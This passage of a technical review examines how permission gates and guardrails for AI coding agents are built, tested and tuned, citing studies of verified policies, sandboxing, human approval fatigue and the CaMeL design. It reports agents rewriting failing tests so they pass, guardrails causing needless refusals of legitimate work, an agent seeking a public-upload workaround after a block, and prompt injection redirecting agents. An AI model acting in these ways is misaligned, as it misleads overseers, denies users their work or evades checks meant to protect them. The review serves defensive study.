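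Nguyen and colleagues tested each version on a new batch of actions before revealing the labels. With 10% of the labels deliberately reversed, VEPA reached an F1 score of about 0.81, and the better of two rivals that keep their lessons as ordinary text reached 0.77. In a separate experiment on a mixture of three benchmarks, removing the checks on proposed edits lowered the score by 0.13, and removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03. Neither safeguard corrects mistakes by the model that fills in the records. If that model records a public recipient as private, the rules will consistently give the wrong verdict.

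### Learning only from failures

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, condensed 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 guardrails. In one example, an agent has to fix a bug without changing the tests, but it rewrites the failing test. The resulting guardrail has five parts:

- When it applies: a test exposes a bug that the agent has to fix.
- What to avoid: changing the test so that it passes.
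- Exception: the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- What to do instead: fix the code and run the test again.
- Stage of work: changing and validating the project.

The exception works like a new predicate because it separates forbidden edits from permitted edits to the same file. The method also merges guardrails, but only if they govern the same decision under equivalent conditions and prescribe the same response. Merging more freely could create new mixed categories.

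Dai and Wang tested the guardrails on 100 unseen tasks, each with one step designed to provoke misbehaviour. Claude Code attempted every task three times with the guardrails and three times without:

| Share of 300 runs | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Some abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned needlessly | 0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task handled correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

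The guardrails helped on balance, but they made the agent too cautious in almost a fifth of runs. One likely reason is that all 461 records were failures, so the method had no examples of needless refusals to show where its prohibitions should stop. An operator who refines a gate only after incidents will probably make the agent too cautious as well, since most incidents are actions the gate wrongly allowed.

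AgentGuard's guardrails are instructions that the agent reads, and they don't intercept its actions. The experiment therefore shows that lessons from failures can transfer to new tasks, but not how well a gate would enforce them.

### Repairs that a language model proposes

A language model can suggest predicates that no library contains, but it can also undo an earlier repair. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) explains that a conventional synthesis program can exclude every candidate that fails an earlier counterexample. A language model lacks this "monotone elimination of prior failures" because it only reads the counterexamples as text, so its next attempt may bring an old failure back.

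AutoCedar compensates by checking every attempt against the whole target. It writes access rules in Cedar, a policy language that a solver can analyse. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, first approves a set of small requirements. From these the software computes a floor L, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling U, the requests that it may allow. The solver then checks whether the set P of requests that the policy allows satisfies

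L ⊆ P ⊆ U.

In one example, a musician shares an album through a web app, and nobody may download a track that is under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, the solver found that the policy wrongly allowed the producer to download an embargoed track. AutoCedar turns such a failure into a message that contains the request and an instruction to tighten the policy. If the policy denies something in the floor, the instruction is to loosen it. AutoCedar also warns the model when its revisions repeat without making progress.

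On 100 tasks with fixed targets, GPT-5.5 found a passing policy for 94 with the verifier's ordinary output and for all 100 with AutoCedar's messages. In another test, Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar's finished policies with independently written correct ones. AutoCedar completed 197 of 200 cases, and 178 of its policies were right. The other 19 fully met their targets, but the targets were wrong. In 17 of those cases, the floor included requests that the correct policy denies. Like the proofs in LEANGUARD, these checks can't detect a target that misstates the requirement.

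The form of the counterexamples matters as well. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of texts, from labelled examples. On the hardest group of simple patterns, the success rate was 3.2% with random examples and 38.1% with counterexamples and repeated rounds of reflection and repair. At medium difficulty, models succeeded in 85.7% of cases when each counterexample described a whole family of texts, compared with 47.6% when each was a single text.

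The models sometimes proposed patterns that contradicted examples already in their instructions, so the researchers' software checked each proposal against every example. A gate's operator can likewise describe a failure as a family of cases, such as "private code sent to any public host", and rerun every earlier case after each edit. But the software in this experiment had the correct pattern and could compute exactly where a proposal differed from it, whereas an operator has no such reference for the rule about private code.

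### Searching a policy for counterexamples

Sistla and colleagues' gate, Tether, provides some of the certainty of program verification. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes the command's system calls, and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as copying a file or uploading it. Like ActPlane, it uses labels to track sensitive data from one file to another.

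The tested policy has 24 rules, enough that its author could miss a gap. The author can state an invariant, such as "secret data never reaches the agent". A language model then tries to prove that no sequence of allowed actions breaks the invariant, or to find a sequence that does. Lean checks the answer and rejects faulty proofs. If the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the author still doesn't know whether the policy guarantees the invariant.

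Sistla and colleagues refined their policy in a loop. A model proposed a version, the researchers ran it on recorded sessions to find rules to improve, and they checked the invariants again. Loosening a rule to remove a false block can't create a miss that the invariants cover, as long as they still hold. The proofs assume that Tether translates system calls correctly. The researchers also had an attacking agent try to get past the gate on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed faults in that translation. These fixes corrected how actions were sorted and didn't split any category.

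The final version blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers used benchmark sessions to refine the policy. The scope excludes attacks that depend on the meaning of a permitted edit, such as a malicious change to code the agent is allowed to modify.

The 74 false blocks show the limits of refinement. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected file without being asked to, and in 7 it contacted a host that the task hadn't declared. Whether those 57 blocks were errors depends partly on the rule. The other 17 came from actions such as searching every file on the machine, which also opens the secret files. The system calls don't show whether the agent used the contents of those files, so Tether can't always distinguish a harmless search from a theft without another source of information.

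### When finer categories are easier to exploit

Even a predicate that the gate always tests correctly can make things worse if somebody is looking for gaps. Researchers discovered a version of this problem in poker programs, which often group similar hands, solve the resulting smaller game, and use its solution in the real one. Finer groups can make a program easier to exploit, although designers presumed they would give stronger play.

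Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, using a game with six cards, small enough to calculate how much a perfect opponent could win from each strategy. The strategy from a model with jacks and queens in one group for both players could lose up to 272.2 thousandths of a bet per hand, while the strategy from a model that separated them for both players could lose up to 359.9.

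A simplified version of another of their examples shows why. The numbers are the player's winnings:

| | Opponent chooses c | Opponent chooses d |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 8 | 0 |
| Player chooses B | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the model of the game leaves out the opponent's option d. If the model contains only B for the player, the player chooses B and always wins at least 5. Adding A makes the model more detailed, but the player now chooses A, which appears to win 8. A real opponent then chooses d, and the player wins nothing.

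Waugh and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the model includes all of the opponent's options. Let S be the set of strategies available to the player. The best result that the player can guarantee is

max over σ in S of (min over every opponent strategy τ of u(σ, τ)),

where u is the player's winnings. A refinement makes S larger, and a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) contains a similar theorem for a class of card games. In practice, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), larger abstractions do tend to produce stronger play, so the harmful cases are exceptions.

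The result only partly applies to gates. An agent that makes honest mistakes isn't searching for the gate's weaknesses, and by Ray's theorem, more information never worsens the best available trade-off when the mix of actions is fixed. The danger arises when an operator tunes a finer gate against a limited list of attacks and then faces an attacker who can use others.

If every recorded leak went to a public repository, the refined push gate, which blocks private code sent to public destinations, would have caught them all. But an attacker who plants instructions in a file can have the agent push the code to the attacker's own private repository, and this gate will allow it. The crude gate that blocks every push would have stopped that leak, but it would also have made 970 false blocks.

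The theorem is a reason to test a refined gate against everything an agent could propose. Tiffany and colleagues approached this by assuming that the attacker fully controlled the agent, and Tether's invariants cover every sequence of its abstract actions. Where neither method is possible, an outside team can look for new attacks after each refinement, as Apollo did, though the team will find only some of them.

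## Deciding what happens to unresolved actions

The refined gate for git pushes still has one mixed category. Of the 35 pushes that would send private code to a public repository, 30 are leaks and 5 are releases that the user had permission to publish. Without a reliable list of approved code, the gate can't separate them. An operator can deal with such a category in six ways:

| Response | When it suits |
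|---|---|
| Block by default | A miss would be very costly, most of the category is forbidden, or nobody is available to ask |
| Ask a person | The person knows something the gate can't find out, and such questions are rare |
| Run the action in isolation | Its useful result can stay in a closed environment until somebody checks it |
| Make the action reversible | The operator can restore everything the action changes and will notice damage in time |
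| Substitute a safer action | Another action meets the same need, such as a draft instead of a sent email |
| Offer fewer, typed tools | The work is predictable enough to list the operations it needs |

### When asking costs least

A classifier abstains when it declines to give a verdict, and a gate that abstains usually escalates the action to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for when to abstain, which compares the expected loss from abstaining with the expected loss from giving a verdict.

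Let p be the probability that an action is forbidden, given everything the gate knows about it. Let M be the cost of a miss, B the cost of a false block and Q the cost of interrupting somebody with a question. If the person always answers correctly, the average costs are

- pM for allowing the action
- (1 − p)B for blocking it
- Q for asking.

Asking is therefore cheapest when

Q/M < p < 1 − Q/B.

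Suppose a leak costs $1,000, a false block costs $20 in lost work and a question costs $1 of somebody's time. The gate should then allow actions whose probability of causing a leak, p, is below 0.1%, block those with p above 95% and ask about the rest. In the leftover category of pushes, p is 30/35, or 86%. Allowing a push costs $857 on average, blocking it costs $2.86 and asking costs $1, so the gate should ask. If a question cost $3, the gate should block the push.

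The rule depends on an accurate p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Many gates don't have a probability to use; for example, CARE's score for shell commands is not a probability.

Abstaining also can't catch a classifier's confident errors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and simulated a rule that forbids one kind of consequence. Enforced with the model's labels, the rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11% and raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%.

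### How well people answer

People don't always answer permission prompts correctly. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands, which a perfect reviewer would nearly always approve. By comparison, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. They may read plans more closely, or they may have more reasons to want a different plan than a different command.

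To measure vigilance directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's judge blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The judge allowed only six commands that a tester refused, so using both reviews would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

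Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The judge's refusal rate didn't change with session length. Fatigue probably explains the testers' drop, although those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who approved fastest from the start.

The experiment is good evidence that people who see many prompts overlook even conspicuous dangers. It is weaker evidence about developers protecting their own work, since the testers used an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. The commands also suited the judge, which does much worse on ambiguous requests like AmPermBench's. The experiment doesn't show how people would do on those requests, or compare how often people and the judge refuse harmless commands.

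Anthropic also compared real manually approved sessions with real auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

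These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 63 contain serious harm, and the pipeline flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Auto mode also wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it and may have had different tasks or more experience. The difference is consistent with the experiment, but it can't establish that auto mode prevented the harm.

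People did much better in Yan's main experiment, in which 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. It proposed 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. Their job was easier than spotting one bad command among dozens, because the prompts described each action in ordinary words and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. Some oversteps were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 participants allowed.

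Another group in the experiment first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the oversteps, and their overall block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on every action. Yan recruited some of the group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, choosing "ask" only postponed the decisions, and the later decisions weren't better.

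### Chow's rule with a fallible reviewer

If the reviewer stops only a share d of forbidden actions and never refuses a permitted one, asking costs

Q + p(1 − d)M.

With the same prices as before, the range in which asking is cheapest shrinks quickly:

| Share of forbidden actions the reviewer stops | Asking is cheapest when p is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% and 95% |
| 90% | 0.11% and 16% |
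| 60% | 0.17% and 4.5% |
| 13.6% | 0.74% and 2.1% |
| 5% | Never |

If a reviewer stops 60% of leaks, asking would cost about $344 per leftover push, compared with $2.86 for blocking, so the gate should block these pushes. When missing a harmful action is this expensive, a fallible reviewer is worth consulting only about actions that are probably harmless.

An operator can help users judge unresolved actions by writing more informative approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A useful prompt about pushing private files to a public repository would name the repository, state that it is public and list the files.

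A system can also ask the user one question instead of several. According to Wang and colleagues, most of the 15 systems they examined ask about single commands or calls, but some, such as the coding agent Devin, ask the user to approve a plan. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let the user vouch for data instead. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy rather than approve ten actions. The user then has to read the whole email, because the confirmation also covers any item a stranger has added.

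The timing of questions also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people corrected agents' mistakes either at the end of a task or at intermediate points chosen by a cost model. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model assumes that users can correct an error and redo the work, so it doesn't cover when to ask about irreversible actions.

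### Limiting the damage

Isolation lets a gate allow an action even when its exact effects are unknown. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default with network access off and in a sandbox that typically confines it to the current workspace. The gate can then allow a script that no analyser can interpret, because the script can't reach much. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often when a judge reviews requests to leave the sandbox than under manual approval.

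Tests and builds work well in an isolated sandbox, but publishing a release doesn't, because its purpose is to change something outside. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything that needs access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The sandbox's output can also do harm later, for example if somebody installs a program that the agent wrote there, so the operator needs to check results as they leave the sandbox.

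Being able to undo an action lowers the cost of wrongly allowing it. If losing a file would cost $1,000 but restoring it costs only $10, then with a perfect reviewer, the gate should start sending deletions for review at a 10% probability of a violation instead of 0.1%. The lower cost applies only if someone notices the deletion while the backup still exists. Records help people notice, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

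Removing a step from an agent's conversation doesn't undo what the step did. Restoring a checkpoint of the whole system can undo changes to local files, but it can't reverse a payment. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money and then crashes. The software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of having paid and may pay again. The record of completed payments therefore has to stay outside the checkpoint.

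Another action can compensate for some external actions, as a refund does for a charge. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that prepare a compensating action for each step and run these actions in reverse order if the task fails. An email that somebody has already read has no comparable remedy. *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions on external systems. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to undo external effects.

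A gate can also delay an action while it is still harmless. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that holding external actions in a buffer for validation reduced irreversible mistakes.

### Safer substitutes and smaller tool sets

Often a slightly different action does the same job with less risk. The agent can move a file to the trash instead of erasing it, or push to a new branch instead of overwriting an old one. A substitute may also be easier to judge. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode blocks certain bulk deletions if the command names its target only through a variable whose value the judge can't see. The agent can propose the deletion again with the path written out so that the judge can assess it.

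Having the agent propose the substitute is usually better than having the gate make the change silently. If a gate changed "send" to "save as draft" without notifying the agent, the agent would continue as though the email had been sent.

A typed tool can remove the difficult category. The operator in the push example could replace the agent's general access to public repositories with one tool that publishes a release, whose only argument is a name from a list that the organisation's staff maintain. The agent could then publish approved releases but couldn't specify any other code. ShellPlan applies a similar idea to the shell, and the admission sets that a gate can decide exactly are another version of it.

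The drawback of allowing only pre-approved actions is that somebody has to foresee what the agent will need. Claude Code has a mode that works this way, which Anthropic recommends for locked-down scripts and automated test pipelines. It could also suit an airline's service desk, but a developer exploring an unfamiliar project would soon need a tool that nobody had approved.

### Separating control from untrusted data

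Even with a short list of tools, an attacker's text may influence which one the agent uses next. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, prevents this by fixing the possible sequences of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program contains every tool call that the task may use, including those in alternative branches.
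2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a fact from a message or document, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Anything computed from the value carries those restrictions too.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

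Suppose the program reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends Bob the time of a meeting. A planted message can change the extracted address, but it can't make the agent delete a file, because the program contains no such step. A policy that allows only trusted recipients then blocks the email to the false address.

The gate no longer has to check whether an unexpected action came from a stranger's text, because that text can't add actions to the plan. It still has to check the data, where one category mixes safe and unsafe cases, so the policy blocks the message even if the address in the channel really is Bob's. CaMeL also doesn't protect against a plan that is mistaken or goes beyond what the user asked, because the privileged model writes the plan.

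How many ordinary tasks an agent can still complete varies with the model and the policies. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports 18 of 48 tasks completed on a smaller set with the policies on. It also reports that letting a user vouch for data recovered tasks that strict policies had made impossible.

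Newer models lose fewer completed tasks under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models on tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL was tested without data policies, so this loss comes from having to plan before seeing the data, and policies could add to it.

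Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to CaMeL and similar designs, because the comparisons count a task as failed if the protected agent would need a person's approval but let the unprotected agent act without any. In practice, a careful operator would make the unprotected agent ask before every consequential action. Under that requirement, with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human help. FIDES, a relative of CaMeL, completed 50.1%, and a version that considered the policies when planning completed 59.1%. An operator who already requires approvals may therefore get a more autonomous agent from a design that appears to perform worse than an unsupervised agent.

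CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that one agent may copy untrusted text into its instructions to another agent, which treats the text as a trusted request. Across the five models they tested, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. None succeeded once the agents passed instructions and data through separate channels.

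Planning is harder when an agent works through a computer's screen, because the privileged model must anticipate what the screen might show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such work average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

### What to tell the agent after a refusal

An agent that receives only an error message may mistake a refusal for a technical fault and look for another way to do the same thing. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next. The failed upload was an ordinary fault, so it was reasonable to look for an alternative, but the one the agent chose would have made the report public.

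A refusal should therefore identify the forbidden effect as well as the command. OpenAI's Codex gives the agent the judge's reason and tells it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. If the judge runs out of time, Codex reports the timeout separately and tells the agent that it doesn't prove the action unsafe. For the push example, a good message would be: "Private code may not go to a public repository by any route. You can push to the team's repository or ask the user to get the release approved."

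If the user disagrees with a refusal, Codex lets them approve one retry of that exact action, but the approval doesn't cover similar actions later. The judge reviews the retry along with the approval, and can still refuse the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

Both products also limit repeated blocks. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total and goes back to asking the user. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. If auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and its errors were independent, the chance of it blocking any given three ordinary actions would be about 1 in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore usually have a common cause. Anthropic's documentation suggests that the judge is probably missing facts about the user's systems, but the agent may also be pursuing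 something it shouldn't.

The limit doesn't make the first three attempts safe, since the judge may miss any of them. For severe harms, the operator also needs a fixed block or isolation.

When nobody is there to ask, the fallback has to be automatic. In March 2026, Anthropic described auto mode as ending an unattended session that reached the limit. According to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. Continuing saves the rest of a long job if the blocks were mistaken, but it also gives an agent pursuing a forbidden effect more attempts. An operator who leaves an agent running overnight with access to valuable systems may prefer the session to stop.
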